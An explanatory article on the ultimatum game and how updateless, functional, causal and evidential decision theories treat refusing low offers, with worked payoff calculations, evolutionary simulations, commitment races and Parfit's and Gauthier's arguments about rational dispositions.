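# Refusing unfair offers in the ultimatum game: how updateless and other non-causal decision theories treat it, and when it deters commitment races

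## The ultimatum game, commitment and the decision theories involved

In the ultimatum game, two players bargain over how to divide a sum of money. The proposer names a division, and the responder accepts or refuses it. If the responder accepts, each player takes the share named. Otherwise, both get nothing. The economist John Harsanyi described games of this kind in 1961, and Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze published the first experimental study in 1982.

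Responders in the ultimatum game often refuse $1 out of $10, even though accepting would leave them with more money. Economists usually explain such a refusal as either a mistake or a sign that the responder cares about something besides money. Some newer decision theories, including updateless decision theory, offer another explanation: a responder who reliably refuses low offers may receive fewer of them, so refusing can make financial sense even for someone who wants only money. This idea is also relevant to commitment races, in which each player gains by fixing a demand before learning the other's, so all commit too early and may make incompatible demands.

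### The $10 game

Two strangers play once, for $10. Offers come in whole dollars from $1 to $9, and an offer of $3 means $3 for the responder and $7 for the proposer. The players cannot haggle or make side deals. Both know the rules and care only about leaving with as much money as possible.

The game is a simplified model of bargaining when no competitive market sets the price. In *Ultimatum Game*, a reference page on the online forum LessWrong, Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of a town with one used car for sale and one potential buyer. The car is worth $5,000 to its owner and $8,000 to the buyer, so a sale at any price in between creates $3,000 of gains for the two to share. A buyer who refuses to pay more than $5,300 leaves the seller a tenth of those gains, equivalent to offering $1 out of $10.

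The standard analysis starts from the last move and works back. If the proposer offers $1, the responder gets $1 by accepting and nothing by refusing, so a responder who wants money accepts. The same goes for every larger offer. The proposer can predict this, so he offers $1 and keeps $9, the split that leaves him the most.

Real proposers and responders both depart from this. Yudkowsky cites one paper in which responders accepted 20% of $1 offers and 96% of $5 offers, and he reports that 85% of proposers offer at least $4.

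### Many stable divisions

Nash equilibrium is a weaker test of stability than the backward argument and allows far more outcomes. Two players' choices form a Nash equilibrium when each is a best response to the other, meaning that it brings the player the most, given what the other player does. The responder's choice here has to be a policy that fixes in advance an answer to every possible offer, because the proposer cannot tell which offer is best without knowing how the responder would treat the others.

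If a responder's policy is to accept $5 or more and refuse anything less, a proposer who offers $5 keeps $5, one who offers $6 keeps $4, and one who offers $4 gets nothing. So $5 is his best offer. Given that offer, the responder cannot improve on her policy either, because only her answer to $5 affects the money and she already accepts it. The two strategies are therefore an equilibrium. The same is true of a responder who refuses everything below $9 and a proposer who offers $9, and of every other threshold from $1 up when the offer matches it.

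In all of these equilibria the responder's refusals cost her nothing, because the proposer never makes an offer that would trigger one. Many game theorists regard that as a defect. In 1965 Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter requirement, subgame perfection, under which each player's behaviour must be a best response from every point of the game onward, including points that the players never expect to reach. If a $4 offer did arrive, refusing it would cost the responder $4, so a policy that includes that refusal fails. The only policy that passes is to accept everything, and the proposer's best reply to it is $1. (If the rules allowed an offer of zero, the responder would be indifferent between accepting and refusing it, and an offer of zero could survive as well.)

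Subgame perfection expresses a common suspicion that people won't carry out a threat when doing so would only hurt them. In an example from *Updateless Decision Theory*, another LessWrong reference page, Alice tells Bob that she will hunt him down and beat him up if he steals from her. Bob steals something small. Going after him now would only add to Alice's losses, and if Bob expects her to take that into account, he has no reason to take the threat seriously. If he had been sure that she would follow through, he wouldn't have stolen from her.

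### Commitment

A negotiator can make a threat believable by removing their own option to back down. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalls that he came up with this idea in graduate school while reading reviews of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he continually saw it used. The Nobel Prize's *Press release* announcing his share of the 2005 economics prize credited him with showing that a party can strengthen its position by overtly worsening its own options.

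The usual illustration of commitment is the game of Chicken. Two drivers speed toward each other, and each can swerve or go straight. If both swerve, neither gains or loses anything. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 point and the other gains 1. If neither swerves, they crash, and each loses 1,000. A driver who is certain that the other will go straight therefore does best to swerve. Suppose one driver pulls off her steering wheel and throws it out the window in full view of the other. Giving up her option to swerve wins her the game, because the other driver now knows she can't swerve and so he does.

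The word "overtly" in the Nobel announcement matters because the trick works only if the other driver sees the wheel thrown out while he can still swerve. If both drivers throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash, which is the danger in a commitment race.

The rules of the ultimatum game give the proposer the advantage of committing first. His offer is final, so he is in effect committed before the responder chooses. Harsanyi concluded in 1961 that a player who can bind himself first should bind himself to the largest demand the game allows. But if the responder could sign a contract, in front of the proposer and before he makes his offer, to refuse anything below $5, he would offer her $5. A contract to refuse anything below $9 would get her $9. The standard game gives her no such contract, and decision theorists disagree about whether she needs one.

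### Causal and evidential decision theory

A decision theory is a rule for choosing, given an agent's beliefs and goals. Under all the theories discussed here, the agent maximises expected payoff, which is the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. The theories differ over which probabilities the agent should use.

Given what she already knows, an agent following causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the act with the best causal effects, while one following evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act that would be the best news. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) expresses the difference in symbols. Let *a* be an act, *o* what the agent has observed, and *U* her payoff. An EDT agent maximises E[*U* | *a*, *o*], the expected payoff in the cases where she observes *o* and does *a*. A CDT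 agent maximises E[*U* | do(*a*), *o*], where "do" means that she imagines setting the act from outside, so that it gives her no evidence about what came before it.

The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take an opaque box alone or take it together with a transparent box that holds $1,000. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a predictor who is right 99% of the time expected her to take it alone, and is empty otherwise. An evidential decision theorist expects an average of $990,000 if she takes only the opaque box and $11,000 if she takes both, so she takes only the opaque box. A causal decision theorist takes both, because the predictor has already filled the opaque box or left it empty, and taking the transparent box as well adds $1,000 in either case.

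CDT and EDT agents disagree in Newcomb's problem because the contents of the opaque box are still unknown and the agent's choice is evidence about them. In the ultimatum game, the responder has already seen the offer when she answers, so her choice gives her no further evidence about it. Accepting $1 both causes the better outcome and is evidence of it, so, as Yudkowsky explains, CDT and EDT responders accept. A proposer who knows he faces either kind of responder offers $1.

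### Updateless and logical decision theories

Updateless decision theory (UDT) removes the condition "given what she already knows". The agent chooses the policy that looked best before she made an observation, and follows it afterwards. She maximises E[*U* | π], where π is a policy, without conditioning on the observation *o*. Wei Dai set out the first version in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009).

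Dai's first version of updateless decision theory chose the response to each observation separately. In 2010 he changed it so that the agent chooses a whole policy at once. *Updateless Decision Theory* illustrates the difference with an example in which somebody flips a coin, shows it to the agent and lets her choose between $10 and $20, but pays nothing if she would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. If she settles each response separately, she may take the $10 because she expects that she would have taken $10 in the other case. Comparing whole policies avoids this, since always taking $20 pays more than always taking $10.

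UDT is one of the logical decision theories (LDT), in which an agent treats her choice as the output of a procedure that others may also predict or run. The best known of the others is functional decision theory (FDT). Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, explain it with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, but if both work properly and both add 6288 and 1048, both will show 7336. In the same way, they argue, an agent who decides what her procedure will output also decides what an accurate predictor of that procedure will have predicted.

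"Functional Decision Theory: A New Theory of Instrumental Rationality" considers two psychological twins, who reason the same way and must each cooperate or defect in separate rooms. Mutual cooperation pays $1,000,000 each and mutual defection $1,000 each, while a lone defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A causal decision theorist defects, since she cannot affect her twin's choice and defecting earns her $1,000 more whatever the twin does. Her twin reasons the same way, so they get $1,000 each. An agent who follows functional decision theory (FDT) assumes that her twin will reach the same conclusion she does, so both cooperate and get $1,000,000 each.

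MacDermott and colleagues separate FDT into updatelessness and a "logical" notion of cause and effect like the one in the calculator example. The twins need the logical notion to cooperate; a version of CDT that is merely updateless still defects. Updatelessness alone is enough in a variant of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent and the agent sees what the predictor did before she chooses. The ultimatum game resembles that variant whenever the proposer bases his offer on a forecast of the responder's policy, because she sees the offer before she answers. This resemblance helps the argument about refusals, because the logical notion is less well established than updatelessness. MacDermott and colleagues concede that nobody can yet explain, even in principle, how an agent would learn from observation and experiment what follows from a change in her own procedure's output.

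### What it means to ignore an observation

The counterfactual mugging is the most awkward case for updatelessness. Nesov posed it in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) with a prize of $10,000, but a prize of $1,000 makes the same point. An honest and accurate predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the player for $100 and gives nothing in return. On tails, it pays her $1,000, but only if it predicts she would have paid the $100 on heads. She knows the rules, and the coin has landed heads.

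| Policy | Result on heads | Result on tails | Expected value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | −$100 | +$1,000 | $450 |
| Refuse when asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, paying is the better policy. Once the coin has landed heads, paying the $100 gains the player nothing. Players who follow CDT or EDT therefore keep their money, though they would gladly have committed to paying if given the chance early enough. For CDT, the commitment must come before the predictor examines the player, because a later one can't influence the prediction. A player who follows UDT pays the $100 without any prior commitment.

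The updateless player knows that the coin landed heads, and her policy can prescribe one act for heads and another for tails. But when she works out which policy is best, she still gives tails the weight of one half that it had before the toss. Whether she should pay also depends on the predictor's accuracy. If it is right with probability *p* about both payers and refusers, paying is worth 500*p* − 50 dollars in expectation and refusing is worth 500(1 − *p*), so paying is better only when *p* is above 55%. If the predictor guesses at random, she keeps her $100, as everyone else does.

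Not everyone finds this persuasive, and Nesov himself ended by asking whether giving up $100 for a purely counterfactual benefit is really winning. Another difficulty is practical, because UDT makes sense only if the agent's earlier self can foresee every situation that might arise, according to *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of reasoning agents. This is easier in the $10 game, which has only nine possible offers, although the responder also needs some prior view of what sort of proposer she will meet.

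A responder who sees a $1 offer is in much the same position as the player who sees heads. Refusing costs her a dollar, and a policy of refusing can earn her money only when a proposer foresees the refusal and offers more. Can such a costly refusal be part of a rational policy, and how does it affect players who try to commit first?

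## How a policy of refusing makes low offers less likely

A CDT responder who sees an offer of *q* dollars compares *q* with nothing and accepts. An updateless responder compares whole policies, and her policy can affect which offer she receives if the proposer has some idea of how she would answer.

### The value of a policy

Before any offer arrives, a policy π is worth the average amount it would bring in:

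V(π) = Σ P(*q* | π) × P(accept *q* | π) × *q*

The sum runs over the nine possible offers. The offer probability, P(*q* | π), is how likely a responder with policy π is to receive an offer of *q*. The acceptance probability, P(accept *q* | π), is 1 or 0 for a responder who always gives the same answer to the same offer, and between 0 and 1 for one who only sometimes refuses it.

If the proposer predicts perfectly and offers the least that the responder would accept, her policy of refusing low offers works as well as a signed contract. She gets $5 instead of $1 by refusing anything below $5, and would get $9 by refusing anything below $9. Such high demands become a serious problem once the proposer can reason the same way.

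CDT and UDT differ here only in how they treat the probability of each offer. If those probabilities did not depend on the responder's policy, each refusal would only remove a positive term from the sum, and an updateless responder would accept every offer, as a CDT responder does.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states the general rule as a procedure. The agent lists every possible mapping *f* from inputs to outputs and picks the one with the highest EU(*f*) = Σ *M*(*f*, *E*)*U*(*E*), where *E* is a possible course of events, *U*(*E*) is its utility and *M*(*f*, *E*) is its weight if the agent implements *f*. When an input arrives, she looks up the output in that mapping without calculating again. In the $10 game the inputs are the nine offers, so a responder who never answers at random has 512 mappings to compare.

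In April 2025 a commenter described the same idea in terms of possible worlds, under a forum post called *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*. The post is about artificial superintelligences (ASIs) that bargain by simulating each other. It describes the worry that whichever side commits first can leave the other a tiny share, which the other then has to accept. The commenter replied that a responder who doesn't follow CDT can still punish a low offer. She gets nothing in the world where she refuses, but her refusal reduces that world's "weight", and so reduces her expected loss from refusing.

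"Weight" here means probability judged before the offer arrives. Refusing an offer doesn't change what was offered, so a responder who turns down $1 loses $1. But if a responder with a policy of refusing gets $1 offers only one time in ten, refusals lose them an average of 10 cents per game, and they may get $5 in each of the other nine games.

The post's author initially found this hard to believe when the proposer has a simpler mind than the responder and can't simulate her. On reflection, the author suggested that a complex mind may still make decisions using simpler procedures, some of which a simpler mind could anticipate. In the $10 game, the proposer only has to guess whether this responder would accept $1.

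### How accurate the proposer has to be

Suppose the proposer reads the responder's policy correctly with probability *r*. He offers $1 if he thinks she accepts everything and $5 if he thinks she refuses anything below $5. A responder who accepts everything gets $1 when he reads her correctly and $5 when he misreads her, so she averages *r* + 5(1 − *r*) = 5 − 4*r* dollars. A responder who refuses anything below $5 gets $5 when he reads her correctly and nothing when he misreads her, because she refuses his $1 offer. She averages 5*r* dollars.

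Refusing is better when 5*r* is greater than 5 − 4*r*, and so when *r* is above 5/9, or about 56%.

| Proposer's accuracy | Accept everything | Refuse below $5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $3.00 | $2.50 |
| 60% | $2.60 | $3.00 |
| 75% | $2.00 | $3.75 |
| 90% | $1.40 | $4.50 |
| 100% | $1.00 | $5.00 |

At 90% accuracy, switching from accepting to refusing raises the chance of a $5 offer, rather than a $1 offer, from 10% to 90%. That 80-point increase is worth $3.20 on average, since the higher offer pays $4 more. The refuser still gets a $1 offer 10% of the time and rejects it, which costs 10 cents on average. The net gain of $3.10 is the gap between the two policies in the table. At 60% accuracy, the gain shrinks to 80 cents and the cost grows to 40 cents, because the refuser gets the low offer 40% of the time.

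The calculation works for any fair offer *f* and low offer *l*. Accepting everything is worth *rl* + (1 − *r*)*f*, and refusing the low offer is worth *rf*. Setting *rf* > *rl* + (1 − *r*)*f* and collecting the terms in *r* gives *r*(2*f* − *l*) > *f*, so refusing is better when

*r* > *f* / (2*f* − *l*)

With a fair share of $5, the required accuracy rises with the size of the low offer.

| Low offer | Accuracy needed for refusal to pay |
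|---|---|
| $1 | 5/9 (56%) |
| $2 | 5/8 (63%) |
| $3 | 5/7 (71%) |
| $4 | 5/6 (83%) |

Refusing $4 is harder to justify because the responder stands to gain only $1 and risks losing $4. As the low offer approaches zero, the prediction accuracy needed to justify refusing falls toward one half, the accuracy of a coin toss.

The proposer may be better at recognising one kind of responder than the other. If he recognises accepters with probability *a* and refusers with probability *b*, a policy of refusing $1 offers earns more on average than accepting them when *b* + 0.8*a* is greater than 1. If he recognises every accepter, accepting everything guarantees an offer of only $1, so refusing is better as long as he recognises more than a fifth of refusers and offers them $5.

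So far the proposer's rule has been an assumption, and whether he would want to follow it depends on how common refusers are. If half of all responders are refusers and he reads them with 60% accuracy, following the rule earns him more. Offering $1 to an apparent refuser would succeed 40% of the time and earn him $3.60 on average, less than the $5 he keeps by offering $5. But if only one responder in ten is a refuser, most apparent refusers at 60% accuracy are misread accepters, and $1 is his best offer to everyone. He would have to be right about 88% of the time to earn more by offering apparent refusers $5. To be offered $5, a lone refuser among accepters therefore needs a proposer who reads responders correctly much more than 5/9 of the time.

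### What each theory does with a $1 offer

EDT and CDT differ in a variant where the proposer seals his offer in an envelope. He predicts 90% of responders correctly and follows the same rule as before. The responder must write down either "I accept anything" or "I accept $5 or more" before opening the envelope.

A CDT responder reasons that the envelope already contains either $1 or $5. If it contains $5, both notes get her $5. If it contains $1, only "I accept anything" gets her the dollar, so she writes that. An EDT responder treats her note as evidence about what the envelope contains. Because 90% of the people who write "$5 or more" have been offered $5, she expects $4.50 from that note and $1.40 from the other. She therefore writes "$5 or more", as an updateless responder does.

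Without the envelope, the responder sees a $1 offer before she answers, as in the ordinary game. An EDT responder then already knows the offer, so refusing is no longer evidence that it is high, and she accepts. The proposer can foresee this, so the EDT responder usually gets $1 offers and averages $1.40, no better than a CDT responder. An updateless responder refuses the $1 and averages $4.50.

| Responder | Note written before opening the envelope | Answer to a visible $1 | Average with visible offers |
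|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Accept anything | Accept | $1.40 |
| EDT | $5 or more | Accept | $1.40 |
| UDT | $5 or more | Refuse | $4.50 |

Oddly, an EDT responder would pay up to $3.10 to avoid seeing the offer before writing her note, if the proposer could foresee that choice too. Yudkowsky and Soares say one advantage of FDT is that its followers never place a negative value on information.

Yudkowsky reaches the same conclusions for players who fully understand each other's decision procedures, though he attributes the refusal specifically to updateless forms of LDT. An LDT proposer facing a CDT or EDT responder can search for a proof that some offer leaves him with all $10. When he finds none, he searches for a proof that some offer leaves him with $9, finds that the responder will accept $1, and offers it. A CDT or EDT proposer facing an updateless responder can simulate her answer to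 every possible offer. He finds that she rejects low offers, so he raises his, even if he considers her irrational.

A CDT responder may understand all of this and want proposers to believe she would refuse low offers. *Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game* explains why a vow alone can't make her a refuser. If she vowed to throw away all her money after accepting a single cent, she would have no reason to do it once she had taken the cent. She would need someone else to enforce the vow, whereas an updateless responder would follow through without enforcement.

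Proponents of FDT also distinguish between a proposer who predicts the responder's answers and one whose offers are merely correlated with them. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the distinction with the smoking lesion problem, which imagines a world where smoking is harmless but an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and gives them cancer. An EDT agent avoids smoking because smoking would be a sign of the lesion. An FDT agent smokes because the lesion does not depend on any prediction of her choice.

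A similar case can arise in the ultimatum game. Suppose that custom in some towns makes proposers generous and responders strict, but proposers there never consider how the responder will answer. An EDT responder who seals her minimum offer in an envelope without knowing which kind of town she is in might write "$5 or more", because being strict is evidence that she lives in a generous town. An FDT responder would accept anything, because the custom doesn't depend on her answer. She has a reason to refuse low offers only if the proposer's thinking tracks her decision. Yudkowsky and Soares add that errors in the proposer's model weaken this dependence without eliminating it, which is the case *r* describes.

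### Fair offers when proposers can learn who accepts less

If the argument so far is right, refusing should be profitable when proposers can find out who refuses. Evolutionary models are one way to test this. Players in these models don't reason about policies. Each has a fixed strategy, and strategies that earn more become more common over time through inheritance or imitation.

*Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game* (Nowak, Page and Sigmund, 2000) presents the best-known model. In its simplest version, players take both roles and can make only a high or a low offer, both less than half of the total. Three strategies matter: selfish players make low offers and accept them, fair players make high offers and refuse low ones, and lenient players make high offers but would accept low ones.

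If proposers know nothing about responders, the population always ends up selfish. In a mix of fair players and lenient players, nobody makes a low offer, so the two strategies earn the same and the number of lenient players changes by chance. Once there are enough of them, selfish players can move in, exploit them with low offers and take over.

Nowak and colleagues then give proposers some information about responders, so that players who normally make high offers give a lenient responder slightly less on average. Even a very small reduction means that lenient players earn less than fair ones, so their numbers no longer drift upward in a fair population. Either the selfish or the fair strategy can take over, depending on how common each is at the start. If the high offer is $4 out of $10 and lenient responders get $1 less, a population of selfish and fair players turns selfish only if more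 than 70% are selfish at the start. When random disturbances keep shifting the population, the fair strategy wins in the long run.

The full version is a computer simulation with 100 players, who can make any offer and set any minimum. Each plays about 50 rounds per generation in each role. A proposer makes his usual offer, or the lowest offer he knows the responder has accepted before, whichever is smaller. One time in ten he lowers this by a random amount, up to a tenth of the total, to test whether the responder will accept less. A fixed fraction of the players learns of each accepted deal. Players have offspring in proportion to their earnings, and offspring copy their parent's strategy with small random changes.

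When no players learn about past deals, offers and the minimums players will accept both stay close to zero, averaged over 100,000 generations. As the fraction of players who learn about past deals increases, both averages rise toward half of the total, with minimums slightly below offers. This can happen without any two players meeting twice.

The simulation gives good evidence that visibility raises offers but weaker evidence that it leads to an equal split. Nowak and colleagues allowed only strategies in which a player's offer and minimum add up to no more than the whole sum. A responder whose minimum is known in advance in effect makes the offer, and they note that without the restriction, proposers with perfect knowledge of responders' minimums end up offering nearly everything.

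In *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021) rebuilt the model without that restriction. They also replaced the record of past deals with a fixed probability that the proposer sees the responder's minimum before making an offer. Proposers have a default offer for when they don't see the minimum, and a limit on how high a minimum they will match when they do. All of these traits can evolve.

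As the probability that a proposer sees the responder's minimum acceptable offer rises from zero, average minimums rise, and so do the offers of proposers who don't see it. Strict responders become common because some proposers can identify them, and the other proposers have to allow for the chance of meeting one. A responder can therefore benefit from other responders' visible policies of refusing even when her own is hidden. At full visibility, the game is a mirror image of the one with no visibility, with the advantage going to the responder instead of the proposer.

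Akdeniz and van Veelen argue that a player always loses by refusing an offer but can gain from being the kind of player who refuses. This matches the policy-value formula, in which each refusal loses *q* but the policy of refusing changes the probabilities of the offers. They also point out that strict responders want proposers to know the minimum they will accept, while unusually lenient ones would rather hide it. Reputation is only one way proposers can learn this, and they cite experimental evidence that people can predict with some success who will refuse, even without knowing anyone's record.

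### Do fair offers need visibility?

Some models produce fair offers even when proposers can't see responders' strategies. *Evolution of fairness in the one-shot anonymous Ultimatum Game* (Rand, Tarnita and colleagues, 2013) reports simulations of 100 players who knew nothing about one another. Strategies that earned more spread only slightly faster than others, and new strategies appeared at random. Over a range of settings, proposers offered between 30% and 50% of the total and responders demanded between 25% and 40%, close to what people do in experiments.

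Akdeniz and van Veelen attribute most of this result to the way new strategies entered the simulation. Each new strategy was a random draw between zero and the whole sum, so the average draw was one half. Selection pulled demands down while the random draws pushed them back up, and with weak enough selection the average could land anywhere between zero and one half. When they instead created new strategies by making small changes to old ones, offers and demands fell. Rand and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. They reported similar results with small changes, and noted that both the average strategy and the most common strategy in their main simulations were fair.

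Experiments give a further reason to doubt that refusals are only noise. If refusing never brought a benefit, the most common minimum should be zero, and higher minimums should be increasingly rare. Akdeniz and van Veelen pooled eight studies of responders' minimums and found fewer minimums below 25% of the total than between 25% and 50%. They conclude that a successful explanation must include some way for refusing to bring a benefit. Visibility is one such way, though the data do not show that it is the right one.

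In *Evolution and the ultimatum game* (2026), Schank and Miller simulated a population inspired by early hunter-gatherers, who lived in groups, needed to accumulate resources before reproducing and had to wait between births. Generous offers evolved reliably only when the model included both the groups and the waiting times. So strict responders can prosper when proposers can tell that they would refuse a low offer, but generous offers in a population don't prove that proposers could tell this.

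### Generous proposers and strict responders

In the models of Nowak and colleagues and of Akdeniz and van Veelen, every player takes both roles. Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues (2026) separated the roles in *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* to compare two ways of spreading fair behaviour. In their model, 100 simulated people are always proposers and another 100 are always responders. With the stakes scaled to $10, proposers offer either $5 or $1, and responders either insist on $5 or accept either offer.

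Song and colleagues then added AI agents whose behaviour never changes. Some are generous proposers that offer $5 to everyone, and others are strict responders that refuse $1. The simulated people compare their earnings with those of others in the same role, including the AI agents, and tend to copy whoever earns more. Selection strength controls how closely the simulated people follow earnings. At 0.1 they copy almost at random, and at 100 they nearly always copy the higher earner.

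A third kind of agent, the predicting proposer, offers $5 to responders who would refuse $1 and offers $1 to the rest.

| AI agents added | Selection strength 0.1 | Selection strength 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Generous proposers | One makes human proposers fair, but responders only partly strict | No number tested makes either side fair |
| Strict responders | One makes both sides fair | About 58 make both sides fair |
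| Predicting proposers | One makes full fairness more likely | About 8 make both sides fair |

Generous proposers do little to encourage responders to refuse low offers, because they pay everyone the same. A lenient responder gets $5 from them just as a strict one does, and also collects $1 from any selfish proposers she meets, so she never earns less. Predicting proposers give responders a reason to be strict, because they pay strict responders $5 and lenient ones $1. In the policy-value formula, they make the offer probability depend on the responder's policy. Strict AI responders change the proposers' incentives instead, by making low offers less profitable for human proposers.

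Generous proposers can still help when strict responders are present. At the highest selection strength, 20 strict responders and 38 generous proposers produced the same result as 58 strict responders alone.

The ranking of the agents is more informative than the exact counts. If all 100 human responders are lenient and 58 AI responders are strict, a $1 offer is accepted 63% of the time and earns the proposer about $5.70 on average, still more than the $5 he keeps from a fair offer. Refusals alone would make low offers unprofitable only if there were more than 80 strict agents, so they do not fully explain the figure of 58.

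Predicting proposers were also more sensitive to the size of the offers. When Song and colleagues varied the payoffs, the selection strength and the number of agents, almost complete fairness emerged in about half of the cases with predicting proposers, compared with about 88% of the cases with generous proposers and strict responders. The latter tests, however, varied the numbers of both kinds of agent together. The predicting proposers also never misjudge a responder. Song and colleagues leave imperfect prediction to future work, but the threshold of 5/9 suggests that it could matter a good deal.

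### Why higher earnings don't settle what is rational

In these models, a strict player refuses low offers because she inherited or copied that strategy, or because someone programmed her with it, not because she decides to. The models compare how much each type of player earns over many encounters. They can show that strict players prosper when proposers can identify them, but not that a player who is offered $1 and is free to take it has a good reason to refuse.

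The model of Nowak and colleagues doesn't distinguish between the decision theories either, because its players play repeatedly. Refusing a low offer keeps the responder from getting a record of accepting one, which causes proposers to offer her more later. A CDT responder with enough rounds ahead of her would refuse for that reason alone. The version by Akdeniz and van Veelen is closer to the one-shot game, since a proposer can see the responder's minimum without knowing her history, but its players still don't choose their minimums.

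A defender of CDT can accept all the results about earnings without agreeing that refusing a low offer is rational. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique of Yudkowsky and Soares, takes this view of the version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. People who take only one box usually leave far richer than those who take both, but the paper argues that taking both is still rational because it always adds $1,000. By the same reasoning, strict responders may leave the ultimatum game richer on average, but a responder who has already received a $1 offer should still take the dollar.

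## Whether refusing is rational once the low offer has arrived

Someone who thinks the responder should accept a $1 offer can still agree that she benefits from being known as a refuser, and even that she should turn herself into one if she gets the chance. But they deny that refusing is rational once she has received the offer.

Philosophers treat this as a dynamic choice problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) defines such problems as cases where a series of choices serves a person badly even though each choice seems to serve her well. A responder who accepts every $1 offer is an example.

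### Seeming to be a refuser and being one

The benefit of being a refuser comes from what the proposer believes, so a responder would do best to look like a refuser and take the dollar anyway. If proposers recognize a refuser 90% of the time, a real refuser averages $4.50, while an impostor who gets $1 offers equally rarely but accepts them averages $4.60.

But the pretence has to be very convincing. If the impostor's chance of a $1 offer is *x*, she averages 5 − 4*x* dollars, which is less than $4.50 if *x* exceeds 12.5%. Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* (1994) concentrates on people who are poor deceivers dealing with good judges of sincerity. Parfit, in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), thinks pretence would often be the better option, but he accepts Gauthier's restriction for the sake of argument. If pretence is ruled out, the responder has to become a real refuser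 to get the benefit.

The responder also needs a way to become someone who refuses low offers. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) distinguishes two. She might have an extra option, such as signing a contract, that settles her later choices. Or she might have the willpower to carry out whatever she plans. A CDT responder can't rely on willpower, for the same reason she can't rely on a vow, so she needs an option like the contract.

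### Parfit's coconut

Suppose she has managed it and a $1 offer arrives anyway. Parfit's best-known argument that she should now accept comes from *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

Two people share a desert island, and neither can hide his intentions from the other. One makes himself a threat-fulfiller, who always carries out his threats even when that is worse for him. He makes the other man his slave by threatening to set off a bomb that would destroy the island. The slave can't escape by killing him, because the bomb explodes unless the threat-fulfiller regularly dials a secret number. But the slave can make himself a threat-ignorer, who never gives in to a threat whatever the cost. The threat-fulfiller sees the change and realises that another threat would end with him blowing himself up, so he stops making threats and the other man is no longer his slave.

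Then both men have bad luck. The threat-fulfiller forgets for a moment that the other man now ignores threats, and says he will blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. The threat-ignorer refuses, so the threat-fulfiller carries out his threat and both men die.

Parfit thinks it was rational for the man to become a threat-ignorer, because the change carried little risk and was almost certain to free him from a wretched life. But he thinks it was still irrational for the man to refuse to hand over the coconut, since the man knew that refusing would kill him and benefit nobody. He concludes that a person can have good reason to acquire a disposition without having good reason to act on it. By the same reasoning, a responder in the $10 game may be right to become a refuser but wrong to turn down the dollar.

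In another of Parfit's examples, Schelling's Case, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. The robber sees him take it, realises that threats are now useless and prepares to leave. Meanwhile, the man beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. These acts achieve nothing, since the robber already knows about the drug. They result from a useful state of mind, but Parfit finds it very hard to believe that this makes them rational.

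### Gauthier's defence of carrying out plans

Gauthier judges a way of making decisions by how well life goes for someone who uses it, including the opportunities it opens up. In his main example, a farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's will be ready a week later. She will help him harvest only if she expects help in return. But he is about to retire to Florida, so he has no reputation to protect, and once his own crops are in he gains nothing by helping her. If he always does what is best for him at the time, she can foresee that he won't return the favour, and both harvest alone. A farmer who can sincerely promise to help, and then does so, ends up better off. Gauthier concludes that keeping the promise is rational.

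Gauthier says the same about Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A donor who is a shrewd judge of intentions will pay someone $1 million at midnight if he believes then that she intends to drink a toxin the next morning. The toxin would make her ill for a day. By morning the money is either in her account or not, so drinking gains her nothing. Gauthier thinks she should still drink it, because forming the plan and carrying it out leaves her far better off than having no plan.

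This defence doesn't transfer easily to the $1 offer. The farmer already has his harvest and the toxin drinker already has her million, but the responder has gained nothing from her policy, because the proposer made a low offer anyway. Gauthier recognised this problem with threats. If a farmer threatens to let a shared lane decay unless his neighbour helps maintain it, and the neighbour stops helping anyway, carrying out the threat leaves the farmer worse off than if he had never made it. Gauthier had once defended carrying out failed threats, including nuclear deterrent threats, but in 1994 he withdrew that defence for a threat made on its own.

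He kept it for threats that belong to a beneficial policy. A firm that always retaliates against price cuts may lose money on one retaliation and still be better off than if it had never adopted the policy. A responder who gets nine $5 offers and one $1 offer over ten games is in a similar position. She has $45 after refusing the $1 offer, while someone who accepts everything would expect $14. Her refusal is rational by Gauthier's revised test. Refusing in a single game isn't, because there are no other gains to offset the lost dollar.

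Parfit separates three versions of Gauthier's principle, which give different answers in the $10 game.

| Acting on a disposition is rational if... | $1 offer in a single game | $1 offer in the last of ten games, after nine $5 offers |
|---|---|---|
| acquiring it seemed likely to make life better | Refuse | Refuse |
| acquiring it has, on balance, made life better | Accept | Refuse |
| having it is making life better now | Accept | Accept |

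Gauthier at first held the view in the top row, and accepted that the threat-ignorer should keep the coconut and die. He later adopted the view in the middle row. Parfit responds with a variation in which ignoring threats once saved the man's life, and rescuers have just landed on the beach. The disposition has been good for him on balance, so on this view he should apparently still let himself be blown up minutes before his rescue. Parfit sees no reason why a past benefit should commit him to doing so. The view in the bottom row avoids this result, but it also permits people to break promises secretly once they have received the benefit, which Gauthier wanted to rule out.

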